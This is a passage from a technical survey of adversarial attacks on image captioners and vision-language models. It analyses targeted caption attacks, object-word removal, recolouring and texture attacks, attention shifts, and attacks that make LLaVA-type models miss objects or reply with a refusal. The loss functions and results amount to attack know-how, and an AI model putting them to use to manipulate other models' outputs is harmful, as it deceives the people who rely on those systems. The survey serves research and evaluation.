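Next the method finds a strong rival caption by running the decoder again with a bonus $\zeta$ added, at each fixed position, to the log probability of every word other than the target word. With $\zeta = 1$, suppose "dog" has probability 0.6 after "a brown" and "cat" has 0.3. The scores are −0.51 for "dog" and −1.20 + 1 = −0.20 for "cat", so the rival is "a brown cat", even though the captioner would already write "dog". The pixel update then raises the probability of the completed target caption and lowers that of the rival. Once "dog" is more than 2.718 times as probable as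 any other word at that position, the search returns the target itself, so there is no rival left to lower. The method repeats the completion up to ten times, with up to ten rounds of rival search and pixel update for each.

The bonus works like the margin of 1 in Show-and-Fool's loss, but the decoder predicts each word of the rival sentence from the rival's own earlier words. If the rival has "cat" where the target has "dog", the decoder predicts the rival's next word after "cat". The attack can therefore compare two whole sentences, which Show-and-Fool's loss cannot do.

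But it only compares the target with rivals that the left-to-right search finds, and that search can miss the strongest rival. In the earlier example of "dog sitting", "dog" had a probability of 0.50 and "cat" 0.18. With the bonus, "cat" scores −0.71 and "dog" −0.69, so the search keeps "dog" and never reaches "cat sleeping", the caption that beam search returns. The loss for the target is then zero, and the attack fails in the same way as Show-and-Fool, whose loss is also at its minimum.

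### Results on *Show, Attend and Tell*

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 validation images from MSCOCO, with five target captions for each. The attacked model had written these captions for other images. From each of the 5,000 complete captions, they made six partial ones, three that left one, two or three words unconstrained and three that fixed only one, two or three words. An attack succeeded if the generated caption matched the target at every fixed position, and failed if the caption was too short to reach one of those positions.

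The table gives their results for *Show, Attend and Tell*, with $\lambda$ = 0.1. The L2 distortions are averages over all attempts, including failures. They use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is half as wide as Show-and-Fool's.

| Target | Success, expectation maximisation | Mean distortion | Success, support vector machine | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.26% | 4.28 | 98.06% | 5.17 |
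| One free word | 91.54% | 4.50 | 91.26% | 5.46 |
| Two free words | 75.90% | 4.69 | 84.66% | 5.71 |
| Three free words | 56.04% | 4.86 | 75.26% | 5.87 |
| One fixed word | 89.08% | 3.03 | 85.00% | 5.25 |
| Two fixed words | 86.20% | 3.56 | 73.10% | 5.68 |
| Three fixed words | 89.20% | 3.66 | 70.80% | 5.87 |

Success falls steadily as the attacker leaves more words free. Xu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the free words, which spreads to the fixed words after them. A target caption with three free words still has many fixed words, and each must appear in its exact position. When the attacker fixes a single word, only that word has to match, which helps explain why this attack succeeds much more often even though it leaves nearly the whole caption free.

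The drop from 99.26% to 56.04% reflects a weakness of the search rather than the captioner's resistance to partial targets, because every image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the version with three blanks. An attacker could therefore fill the blanks with plausible words, run the complete-caption attack, and expect a higher success rate with less distortion. When only one word matters, however, the partial attack needs about 30% less distortion than the complete-caption attack, though it fails more often.

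Failed attempts often still placed some of the fixed words correctly. With three free words, expectation maximisation placed 80.0% of the fixed words correctly on average. It placed all of them in 56.04% of attempts, so the failed attempts must have averaged about 55%.

The support vector machine's performance drops less as the number of free words grows, perhaps because it uses only one filling while expectation maximisation uses as many as 27. This does not explain the lower half of the table, where most words are free and expectation maximisation does better. Xu and colleagues decline to rank the methods because both depend on $\lambda$ and the second also depends on $\zeta$.

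In one of their examples, the target for a photograph of a bathroom was "A man riding _ _ down a street", and *Show, Attend and Tell* filled the gap with "a skateboard". When they fixed only a few words, the rest of the caption often described the real picture. Fixing "man" and "standing" as the second and third words for a photograph of giraffes in an enclosure gave "A man standing next to a giraffe standing next to a fence". Fixing "riding" as the third word for the bathroom gave "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom", which counts as a success although it isn't grammatical. The captioner generated "small" before "riding", and the target did not restrict that position.

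Two failures in Xu and colleagues' supplement show how the language prior can work against the attack. The target "A _ of people playing _ game of soccer", where _ marks a free position, produced "A small of people playing soccer in a field". The captioner filled the second free position with "soccer", a common word after "playing", and "game of soccer" hardly ever follows "playing soccer" in the training captions. Another target required "in" two positions after "is", but the captioner wrote "A man is holding a brothers in his hand", which places "in" two positions too late. That caption would have counted as a success in a keyword attack.

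### How much distortion does success need?

Raising $\lambda$ makes the attack keep the perturbation smaller, at some cost in success. Xu and colleagues varied it for complete captions on *Show, Attend and Tell*, using expectation maximisation:

| $\lambda$ | Success | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.56% | 8.64 |
| 0.01 | 99.52% | 7.67 |
| 0.1 | 99.26% | 4.28 |
| 1 | 94.02% | 1.69 |
| 10 | 41.26% | 0.75 |
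| 100 | 1.18% | 0.27 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the distortion by about 60% and lowers the success rate by only five percentage points. The next step roughly halves the distortion again, but more than half of the previously successful attacks fail. At the other end of the table, doubling the distortion from 4.28 to 8.64 raises the success rate by 0.3 points. Each success rate therefore describes a captioner at a chosen distortion, and a comparison of two attacks at a single $\lambda$ may reflect little more than where each attack falls on its own curve of success against distortion.

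### Why did Show-and-Fool fall from 95.8% to 65.9%?

Xu and colleagues compared their methods with Show-and-Fool on one trained copy of Show and Tell, with complete captions as targets and a trade-off weight of 1 throughout. Expectation maximisation produced the exact target in 71.34% of attempts, Show-and-Fool's margin loss in 65.86%, and the support vector machine in 49.96%. Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for the same margin loss on the same type of captioner.

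The original study searched for a value of $c$ for each image, but the comparison kept $c$ at 1. An image that needed $c = 10$ therefore counted as a success in the original study and a failure in the comparison.

The missing search can't be the whole explanation. Too small a $c$ should leave the image nearly unchanged, but the margin loss produced a mean distortion of 1.74 in the comparison. On the same pixel scale, Chen and colleagues' distortion averaged 1.11 for successful attacks (2.213 before conversion) and was only 0.86 for their failed images at $c = 1$. The new runs therefore distorted the images more, even though they succeeded less often.

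The margin constant of 10,000, the default in the released code, probably caused much of the extra distortion, because the attack kept changing the image to enlarge leads that were already sufficient. A test in the supplement is consistent with this, although it used the support vector machine and *Show, Attend and Tell*. With $\lambda$ = 1, raising the bonus $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 10 increased the mean distortion from 2.26 to 3.22 and lowered success from 91.56% to 80.26%.

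The choice of targets may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used sentences that the attacked copy of the captioner had written. Xu and colleagues say they reused their existing 5,000 targets. These probably came from a different copy, trained in other software, and may include sentences that the attacked copy seldom wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of trained copy affects the result. On their own copy of Show and Tell, with the same type of encoder, expectation maximisation reached only 44.04%, even with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 that allowed more distortion.

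The comparison also provides little evidence about the new method, whose contribution is its treatment of free words, because a complete caption has no free words to estimate. Expectation maximisation then reduces to maximising the log probability of the target minus a penalty for distortion, which is the objective of Chen and colleagues' log-probability loss with $c = 1/\lambda$. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, that loss did about as well as the margin loss, but Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The gap between 71.34% and 65.86% is therefore best read as a gap between two old losses, one of them run with an unfavourable constant.

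### Removing a word

To remove "woman" from a caption, an attacker must make some other word outrank it at every position. Suppressing it only where it first appeared isn't enough, because the replacement changes the input for all later words, and "woman" may return further on. An attacker could easily meet this condition by making the captioner describe something else entirely, such as a bathroom, but then the caption would no longer mention tennis either. The difficult part is keeping the description of everything else.

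In *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) try to remove target words from a caption while keeping the caption accurate. They call this task masked image captioning and present it as a way to control what a captioner mentions. Their method, Show, Mask, and Tell, trains a generator of adversarial noise using a loss with separate terms for removing the target words, keeping the caption accurate, and filtering the noise. On a benchmark they built from MSCOCO, it removed 93.8% of the target words from one model's captions and 91.9% from another's, with caption accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4%.

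The removal rates are easier to interpret than the accuracies, because the abstract relates accuracy to "the remaining visual content" without giving a formula. If 97.3% were the share of captions that stayed correct apart from the removed word, and the removal rate also counted captions, then at least 91.1% of captions would meet both conditions. If it were instead the ratio of an average quality score after the attack to the score before it, the average could hide a few ruined captions, and the number that lost the word but kept everything else would be unknown. Synonyms also make the results harder to interpret, because a caption that replaces "woman" with "lady" has lost the word but still mentions the person.

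Zhang and colleagues later tested a looser form of removal, using a patch that a person can print and wear. They took about 2,000 images whose ordinary captions contained one of eleven words for people, such as "man" or "girl", and counted a success when the new caption contained none of the eleven. They designed each patch to produce a specific unrelated caption, but any other caption without those words also counted. On one captioner, a patch designed to produce a sentence about elephants produced that exact sentence in 60.1% of cases and removed the words for people in 97.9%. The 97.9% is not comparable with Ji and colleagues' 93.8%, because Ji and colleagues also required the attack to preserve the rest of the caption.

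An attacker can also avoid the problem of defining "the rest" by writing out the caption they want. *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024) does this with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and scores how well they match. The attacker writes a second caption that is as similar as possible to the original but leaves out the object. The perturbation lowers the image's match with the original caption and raises its match with the second. For "a woman with a dog on a beach", the second caption might be "a woman on a beach", which states what the caption should keep. However, CLIP scores each caption as a whole, so the loss doesn't control individual words, and a captioner given the altered image may still mention the dog or drop the beach.

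## How did changes of colour and texture turn one noun into "dog"?

Most of the attacks described so far make small changes to the image, but Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*, allow large ones, provided the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. Their cAdv attack recolours an image, and their tAdv attack adds texture from another image. They developed both mainly against image classifiers, then tried them on the convolutional captioner of Aneja and colleagues. The caption of one photograph changed from "a woman is holding a donut in her mouth" to "a dog is holding a donut in her mouth", and a figure shows the attention maps for the two nouns side by side. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* is the 2020 conference version.

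### Recolouring through a fixed network

cAdv converts the photograph to CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. It keeps the lightness channel, $X_L$, and discards the other two. A ready-made colourisation network, which other researchers had trained to colour greyscale photographs, then fills in new colours. This network accepts hints from its user, in the form of colour samples $X_{ab}$ and a mask $M$ that marks where in the picture they belong. A blue dot on an umbrella, for example, should make the network paint the umbrella blue up to its edges.

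The attack computes the hints instead of asking a person for them. With $C$ for the colourisation network, $F$ for the model under attack, $t$ for the target and $J$ for the cross-entropy loss, it solves

$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big).$$

At each step, the colourisation network colours the photograph, the attacked model processes the result, and the gradient of the loss runs back through both networks to the hints and the mask. The weights of both networks stay fixed. If a slightly redder hint on the umbrella lowers the loss, the umbrella in the next version is redder.

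Because the lightness channel stays the same, a greyscale print of the attacked photograph would look almost exactly like one of the original. The attack therefore can't draw the outline of a dog in light and shade. Bhattad and colleagues noticed blobs in the attacked images where the colour changes but the lightness does not. In natural photographs, most colour changes occur along edges, so they suspect, but did not test, that classifiers have never learned to handle such blobs.

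Some objects have one plausible colour (a road is usually grey) and others have many. To preserve the colours of the first kind, cAdv sorts the pixels into eight clusters by their original colours, measures the colourisation network's uncertainty about each cluster, and takes its starting hints from the *k* clusters with the least uncertainty. A small *k* lets the attack recolour most of the picture, while *k* = 8 spreads the hints over all the clusters and keeps the colours closer to the originals. The main classifier experiments use 50 hints.

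Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the weights of the colourisation network. The colours became unrealistic, but they often suited the target. With "golf cart" as the target label, a green tint covered the whole image, and with "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. They infer that classifiers associate certain classes with certain colours, and they count this explainability among the advantages of their attacks. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020) instead classifies cAdv as an attack that people cannot interpret, because nobody can follow how the neural network does the colouring. Bhattad and colleagues report no characteristic colour for "dog", so the captioning experiment does not help resolve this disagreement.

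### Adding texture from another photograph

tAdv changes the pixels directly. It needs a texture source, which is an ordinary photograph of the target class whose features lie close to those of the photograph under attack. For captions, the source comes from ImageNet. Random photographs also worked as sources in the classifier experiments, but they left clearly visible traces.

To compare textures, tAdv runs both photographs through VGG19, an image classifier. Every filter in this network produces a map of its responses across the picture. A Gram matrix records how strongly pairs of filters respond at the same places. tAdv pairs filters from adjacent layers $m$ and $n$, after enlarging the coarser map to the size of the finer one:

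$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I) = \sum_{p} f_{i,p}^{m}(I)\; \tilde{f}_{j,p}^{\,n}(I).$$

Here $f_{i,p}^{m}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$, and the tilde marks the enlarged map. Suppose one filter responds with 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and another with 1, 3 and 0. The matrix entry for this pair is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. Shuffling the positions in both maps in the same way would still give 2, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where. A photograph of a dog can therefore contribute the dog's fur without its shape.

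The texture loss adds up the squared differences between the Gram entries of the two photographs. It also divides them by the spread of the attacked photograph's own entries, which keeps the picture from turning into something like a painting. The full objective is

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{texture}} + \beta\, J,$$

usually with $\alpha$ = 250 and $\beta$ = 0.001 against classifiers, where the optimiser takes only 14 steps.

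The adversarial term $J$ seems to account for much of the attack's success, despite its small weight. In a test from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, texture alone ($\beta$ = 0) produced the target label in 25.00% of cases at $\alpha$ = 250, and setting $\beta$ to 0.0001 raised this to 99.88%. The table gives texture alone a success rate of 95.92% or more at higher values of $\alpha$, but those entries are identical to those in the row below and are probably a copying error. When $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ only rescales the whole loss, so doubling it should not raise success from 25% to 99.61%.

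### From a label to a caption

A classifier attack has one target label. For a caption, Bhattad and colleagues sum the cross-entropy over the word positions $w$ of the target caption:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = \sum_{w} J\big(F(I)_w,\, t_w\big).$$

This is Show-and-Fool's log-probability loss without the distortion penalty, assuming the decoder receives the target words through teacher forcing. The formula doesn't specify whether it does.

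Suppose the original photograph gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 at the second position and gives each of the other eight words in "a dog is holding a donut in her mouth" 0.9. "Dog" then contributes 6.91 to a total loss of 7.75, so reducing the loss mostly means making "dog" more likely. The other words contribute more if the new colours, or the word "dog", make a later word such as "donut" less likely.

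To attack captions, cAdv starts with the original colours of the whole photograph as hints. Bhattad and colleagues chose this to keep the result realistic, and accepted less variety in the colours. The choice is odd because 500 hints often gave unrealistic pictures in their own classifier experiments, where the attack had to match too many local colours at once. tAdv adds the caption loss to its texture loss. Both attacks stop when the captioner produces the target caption and continues to do so in the following iterations. This rule doesn't cover attempts that never reach the target, and Bhattad and colleagues give no maximum number of steps.

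They chose this captioner partly because they believed it avoids the vanishing gradients and overconfident predictions of LSTM captioners. Aneja and colleagues had measured both on the version without attention. Its word probabilities were more evenly spread than an LSTM's, and during training its gradient shrank by a factor of about 10 on the way back to the word embeddings, compared with about 100 for the LSTM. Both properties might help an attacker who follows gradients, although the gradient was measured back to the word embeddings, not to the pixels.

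### Four captions and their attention maps

The photographs came from MSCOCO. An overview figure shows two words changing at once: "stop sign" became "cat sitting" under cAdv and "umbrella is" under tAdv. In the examples with attention maps, the target was "dog" or "bird" as the second word. The appendix of *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* prints four examples:

| Original word | Target word | Caption after the attack |
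|---|---|---|
| banana | dog | "a dog sitting on top of a table" |
| clock | bird | "a bird tower in the middle of a city" |
| woman | dog | "a dog is holding a donut in her mouth" |
| man | bird | "a bird boy sitting on a bench with a skateboard" |

The new caption in the last example has an extra word, "boy", compared with the original, "a man sitting on a bench with a skateboard", so it is not a one-word substitution. Unless this is a misprint, the attack missed its stated goal, although it did place "bird" second.

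In "a bird tower", the word "tower" must have come from the picture, because the language prior gives it hardly any support after "a bird". Either the tower is still visible or the attack strengthened it. "Her mouth" likewise survived the change from a woman to a dog. These leftovers suggest that the attack kept the rest of the sentence in place around the new noun, even where the result makes little sense.

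Each example comes with two maps, such as "Attention for clock" and "Attention for bird". Bhattad and colleagues present them as showing the corresponding change in the attention mask, but they do not describe where the attention moved or measure how much. They also include no control, such as an equally recoloured photograph whose caption stayed the same, so readers can't tell whether a shift in attention is tied to the new word or would follow any large change of colour.

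Bhattad and colleagues also do not state which attention map the figures show. The captioner computes attention in three layers, and the figures could show one of these or an average.

It is also unclear which position the attention map for "woman" comes from. The captioner predicts "woman" at the position where its input is "a", and predicts "is" at the next position, where its input is "woman". Aneja and colleagues describe their own maps as the weights used when predicting each word, and Bhattad and colleagues may have followed them, but the phrase "attention mask of that word" fits either position. If the map comes from the position where the word is predicted, the input was "a" both before and after the attack, so only the altered pixels can have moved the attention. If it comes from the next position, the input changed from "woman" to "dog", which could move the attention even if the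 photograph were unchanged.

Bhattad and colleagues call the captioning experiment a proof of concept, which is fair because they report no success rate, number of attempts or distortion for the attacked captions. The examples show that recolouring or retexturing a photograph can replace one noun in its caption, but not how often this works.

### Do the pictures look natural?

Bhattad and colleagues have better evidence on how the images look, though it comes from the classifier attacks. They hired 598 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, workers saw an altered and an unaltered picture for three seconds and chose which was realistic. The preference score is the share of trials in which they chose the altered picture, so 0.5 means they could not tell the difference.

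The score was 0.476 for cAdv with *k* = 8 and 0.433 for tAdv. Bhattad and colleagues rightly conclude that workers had a hard time distinguishing the pictures, but the pictures were not quite indistinguishable. With 600 pairs per attack and at least ten workers for each pair, chance alone would typically move a score by less than 0.01. Workers chose the original over the tAdv version 56.7% of the time, so they almost certainly noticed some difference.

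Each attack used 200 altered images but 600 different pairs, which suggests that altered images were sometimes paired with photographs other than their originals. Workers would then have judged which scene looked more real, and small flaws would have mattered less. The scores for separate classes support this. cAdv with *k* = 4 scored 0.65 for the merganser, a kind of duck, and 0.30 for photocopiers. The iterative gradient sign method, whose changes are much smaller, scored 0.75 and 0.27. An almost invisible change can't make a duck look much more real than the original photograph, so workers probably preferred ducks to photocopiers. The conference version also attributes these differences to the workers' bias towards certain classes.

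Bhattad and colleagues let the gradient sign method make larger changes to show that size alone doesn't explain the scores. At a mean L-infinity distortion of 0.347, the method's score fell to 0.332, while cAdv with *k* = 8 scored 0.476 at a distortion of 0.425. But on the L2 measure in the same table, the gradient sign method's changes were twice as large as cAdv's (0.119 against 0.059) and nearly three times as large as tAdv's (0.041). (These can't be plain L2 norms, which are never smaller than the L-infinity norm, so they must be averages of some kind.) The comparison therefore favours the new attacks, although cAdv's smooth colours probably look more natural than noise of the same total size.

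An image can look "natural" even when its colours have changed. A blue umbrella turned red looks ordinary to someone who never saw the blue one. The study measured whether a stranger would suspect the picture, but someone who knows the original might notice the attack at once.

The study included no pictures from caption attacks. Bhattad and colleagues only assert that such pictures have no visible artefacts.

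### After JPEG compression

Small perturbations often fail after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Bhattad and colleagues attacked the classifier ResNet-50, compressed the altered images at a JPEG quality of 75 and classified them again. The table shows the share that ResNet-50 still misclassified, next to the preference scores.

| Attack | Preference score | Mean L-infinity distortion | Still misclassified after JPEG |
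|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv, *k* = 1 | 0.427 | not given | 52.33% |
| cAdv, *k* = 2 | 0.437 | 0.489 | 46.61% |
| cAdv, *k* = 4 | 0.473 | 0.448 | 42.61% |
| cAdv, *k* = 8 | 0.476 | 0.425 | 38.22% |
| tAdv | 0.433 | 0.198 | 32.89% |
| Iterative gradient sign | about 0.50 | about 0.05 | 12.73% |
| Carlini and Wagner | about 0.50 | about 0.05 | 11.50% |

cAdv with four clusters survived compression nearly four times as often as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Bhattad and colleagues credit the large and smooth changes of colour. The two causes are hard to separate, because Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, and such a change is easy to undo. Within cAdv, there is a trade-off: the fewer clusters supply hints, the more images survive compression and the less natural they look.

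cAdv's advantage did not extend to every kind of processing. When Bhattad and colleagues reduced the colours to five bits per channel, 86.66% of the gradient sign images still fooled the classifier, compared with 69.67% for cAdv with four clusters. After smoothing over 2 × 2 pixels, the rate was about 34% for both.

The new attacks also transferred somewhat better. Images made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled another classifier, DenseNet-121, in 28.56% of cases with cAdv and 24.51% with tAdv, compared with 16.50% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

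All of these figures are for classifiers. Bhattad and colleagues did not compress the images from the caption attacks or try them on a second captioner. The tables are labelled as misclassification rates, so any wrong label apparently counted as a success. The standard would be much stricter for a compressed photograph of the woman with the donut, because the captioner would still have to write "dog" and the same eight words around it.

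### Is one word harder to change than a label?

Bhattad and colleagues say that changing exactly one word of a caption is harder than attacking a classifier, because untargeted attacks often produce captions that make no sense. That may be true, but changing a chosen word is a targeted attack. They also give no success rate for captions to compare with their rates for target labels on ResNet-50, which are 99.78% for cAdv with four clusters and 97.99% for tAdv.

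There is some reason to believe them. Substituting one word is harder than attacking a classifier's single output because every word in the caption has to come out right, and the new word affects the words generated after it.

But most of the target caption is already in place. Attacks on other captioners had to replace nearly the whole sentence, and the best of them still produced the exact target more than 95% of the time. However, those targets were sentences a captioner had written, and "a bird tower in the middle of a city" probably is not. So changing one word could be easier than replacing the whole sentence when the new word fits the words around it, and harder when it clashes with them.

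The choice of word and position probably helped as well. Almost any singular noun can follow "a" at the start of a caption, and dogs and birds are common in MSCOCO. Replacing "holding", or putting "dog" where the captioner expects "of", might be much harder. A fair comparison of captions with labels would require attacking both on the same photographs, with the same encoder and amount of distortion, and counting the failures. Bhattad and colleagues used ImageNet photographs for the labels, MSCOCO photographs for the captions, and different settings for each.

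## Why does the attention map move when a word is forced?

Attacks on captions raise the probability of the target words, and their losses have no attention term. But the new word's attention map often differs from the old word's. The pixel changes that put new content into the features may also change the attention weights as a side effect. Or the change in the weights may make the target word more likely, in which case optimizing the loss favors moving the map.

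### Two ways to raise the same logit

The decoder receives the attended vector $v = \sum_i a_i c_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight of region $i$ and $c_i$ is its feature vector. A small change in the pixels changes $v$ by

$$dv = \sum_i a_i\, dc_i + \sum_i c_i\, da_i.$$

The first sum is the effect of new features under the old weights, and the second is the effect of new weights on the old features. With $s_k$ for the score of region $k$, the derivative of the softmax is

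$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_k} = a_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - a_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ equals 1 if $i$ and $k$ are the same region and 0 otherwise. Take the earlier example of three regions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A small rise in the third score increases the third weight at a rate of 0.090 × 0.910 = 0.082 and lowers the other two at rates of 0.060 and 0.022. The gains and losses cancel because the weights must sum to 1. An attack that raises the score of one region therefore dims the rest of the map, even where it leaves the features alone.

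In this example, each region also has some "dog" evidence, which is the amount its features would raise the logit of "dog" if that region had all the weight. The decoder receives the weighted total of this evidence. A real decoder passes $v$ through further layers, so the logit would not follow the total exactly. The table shows two attacks that start from the same map.

| State | "Dog" evidence in regions 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Total |
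|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, before | 0, 0, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 |
| First attack, after adding evidence to region 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.00 |
| Second attack, before | 0, 0, 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.27 |
| Second attack, after raising region 3's score from 0 to 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | 2.00 |

Both attacks end with the same evidence for "dog". The first leaves the attention map unchanged, while the second moves the brightest patch from region 1 to region 3. An attacker can therefore force the same word with or without visibly shifting the map.

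The second attack has an advantage if region 1 shows the woman from the original caption. If that region's evidence for "woman" is 3, the total for "woman" is 2.00 before either attack. The first attack doesn't change this total, so the two words tie, and the attacker must add more evidence for "dog" or remove some for "woman". The second attack cuts the total for "woman" to 0.73 because it lowers region 1's weight to 0.245. This may be one reason maps move when an attack replaces the main noun.

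Combining the two formulas shows when it pays to change the weights. The second sum in $dv$ becomes

$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i - v)\, ds_i,$$

so a rise in a region's score pulls the attended vector towards that region's features. The pull is strong if the region already has a good share of the weight and its features differ from the current mixture. In the second attack, raising region 3's score by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the total for "dog", whereas adding 0.1 of evidence to the same region adds only 0.009. If no region looks anything like a dog, changing the scores achieves nothing, and the attack has to put new content into the features.

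### Why the two changes usually come together

In a real captioner, new content usually changes the weights too. In Aneja and colleagues' captioner, $c_i$ also determines the region's score, through its dot product with the query. Suppose the query and the "dog" direction in feature space both have length 1, and an attack adds "dog" evidence of 3 to region 1. If the two directions are at right angles, the score stays at 2 and the total is 2.00, as in the table. If they are 60° apart, the score rises by 1.5, the region's weight increases to 0.90 and the total reaches 2.70. If they are 120° apart, the score falls by 1.5, the weight drops to 0.31 and the total is 0.92. Region 2 is then the brightest, even though the attack added the "dog" evidence to region 1.

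The query also depends on the picture, through the whole-image vector, so changing the pixels can change the scores of all 49 regions at once. New content in the first layer can also move the maps of the second and third layers.

In principle, an attacker could still avoid a visible shift. A map stays the same if all 49 scores change by the same amount, which sets 48 conditions per layer, or 144 for the three maps of one word. An image has 150,528 pixel values, so these conditions leave plenty of freedom for small changes, though forcing the word might then require more distortion.

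Current vision-language models compute attention weights from keys and content from values, so an attacker can target either. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, tried both to hide objects from three older models. They attacked the image encoder, where patches of the picture attend to one another. One version of the attack reduced the attention weights of patches inside a box around the object, another shrank those patches' value vectors, and a third did both. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they asked each model whether the object was in the image. All three models had recognised every object before the attack, and the table shows how often they still did afterwards.

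| Target of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Instruct-BLIP | BLIP2-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 7.0% | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| Values only | 58.3% | 10.6% | 10.65% |
| Both | 1.7% | 10.5% | 6.1% |

Each route worked on its own in at least two of the models, but their ranking varied by model. The values-only attack did poorly on LLaVA, where it covered only the first encoder layer, compared with 24 layers in the other two models. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that this contributed. The LLaVA attack also blurred the object in the picture, and the model often named something related instead, such as "bird" for a hen.

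Adding the value term to the attention term helped by about the same amount whether its relative weight was 0.1 or 5. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that the value term has much larger gradients than the attention term, probably because of the softmax. This fits the derivative above, in which the factor $a_i$ is small when hundreds of patches share the attention weight.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the two routes. The "attention weights only" attack included only those weights in its loss, but changing the pixels could also change the values, which weren't held constant. The attacks also had no fixed limit on distortion, so one version may have succeeded partly because it changed the image more. Forcing a word also differs from hiding an object because it requires evidence for something new, not just the removal of existing evidence.

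The later *V-Attack* (2025) steers the output towards chosen content by enhancing and manipulating value features. It describes these features as rich and disentangled, which would let an attacker change one concept without disturbing the others. Its average success rate is 36% higher than that of the baselines. This supports the view that attacks can change the output of newer models through the values, but it doesn't show that the models' attention maps stay the same, because changed values in one layer affect the queries and keys in the next.

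### What comes first, the map or the word?

At each position, the captioner computes the attention map before it chooses the word. In the "dog" examples, the first word stays the same, so only the changed pixels can have moved the map used to predict the new noun. Later maps may reflect both the pixels and the altered sentence, because "dog" changes the query for the next word. If an attack also changes the first word, a shift in the map at the second position can no longer be attributed to the pixels alone.

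Visual question answering avoids this complication when the model picks a single answer from a fixed list, because the question stays the same and the model computes its attention without any generated word as input. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), a third group with a first author named Xu, attacked two such models, MCB and N2NMN, in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*. MCB uses one network for all questions, while N2NMN assembles a network from modules to suit each question. The researchers chose 100 triples by hand, each containing an image, a question and a plausible wrong answer, and both models gave the attacker's answer for all 100.

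Their figure shows the attention maps for three of these. In one, the attack changes the answer to a question about what a sign says from "stop" to "one way". Both models attended to the stop sign in the original picture and to a street sign in the attacked one. In another, the attack changes the answer from a train to a bus, and attention moves from the rail tracks to the windows. Xu and colleagues suggest that these regions suited the new answers, since street signs and one-way signs are both long metal plates, and the train's windows look like those of a bus.

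No generated word came before these shifts, so the pixels must have caused them. The examples resemble the second attack in the table above, which moves weight to a region that already holds some evidence for the target. But we can't confirm this from the maps, because the attack may have changed the features of the street sign too.

Xu and colleagues call this part of their study qualitative and report no measure of how far or how often attention moved. Their attack could also make rather large changes to the image. It limited the root-mean-square change per pixel value to 20, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and nothing favored a smaller perturbation once it was safely within that limit. Show-and-Fool's average change for complete sentences was about half a step on that scale. A perturbation near the limit might move attention much further than the new answer required.

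### A test that separates pixels from words

For later words in the caption, a two-by-two test can separate the effect of the attacked image on the attention map from the effect of the forced word. The researcher runs the captioner twice on each image, clean and attacked, using teacher forcing to supply the original word in one run and the forced word in the other. Each of the four runs gives an attention map for the next position.

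This invented example has only two regions, the woman's face and the background. After the captioner generates "a woman" from the clean image, the face scores 2 points higher than the background. Replacing "woman" with "dog" lowers this lead by 1 point, and so does replacing the clean image with the attacked one. The table gives the attention weight on the face when the captioner predicts the third word.

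| Image | After "a woman" | After "a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Attacked | 0.731 | 0.500 |

In the first column, changing only the pixels lowers the weight by 0.150. In the first row, changing only the word also lowers it by 0.150. Changing both lowers it by 0.381, which is 0.081 more than the sum of the separate drops. The softmax causes this extra drop. The attack and the word don't otherwise reinforce each other, because their effects on the score add up exactly in this example. It therefore makes sense to compare both scores and weights.

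A real attack might also produce a true interaction. Under teacher forcing, attackers tune the pixels for the third position with "a dog" as the preceding words, and the same pixels may have a quite different effect after "a woman". A useful experiment would repeat the four runs on many images and add a control with random noise of the same size.

The "dog" figures in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* compare only two cells of this table, the clean image with the original word and the attacked image with the new word. If those maps come from the position after the noun, comparing them can't separate the two causes.

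Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, altered images so that a vision-language model would respond "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", and tracked the model's attention during the attack. In layer 15 of InternVL-2.5-8B, some heads gradually shifted attention from the question tokens to the image tokens, while others hardly changed. This shift is between text and image, so it doesn't show whether attention moved from one part of the image to another.

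The attack's loss uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the target words instead of its own output. If the attention maps came from teacher-forced runs, the words stayed constant and the shift was due to the pixels. However, the figure presents the tokens as part of the generated response. In that case, the model would still have been generating an ordinary answer early in the attack, so the words may have changed along with the image and contributed to the shift.

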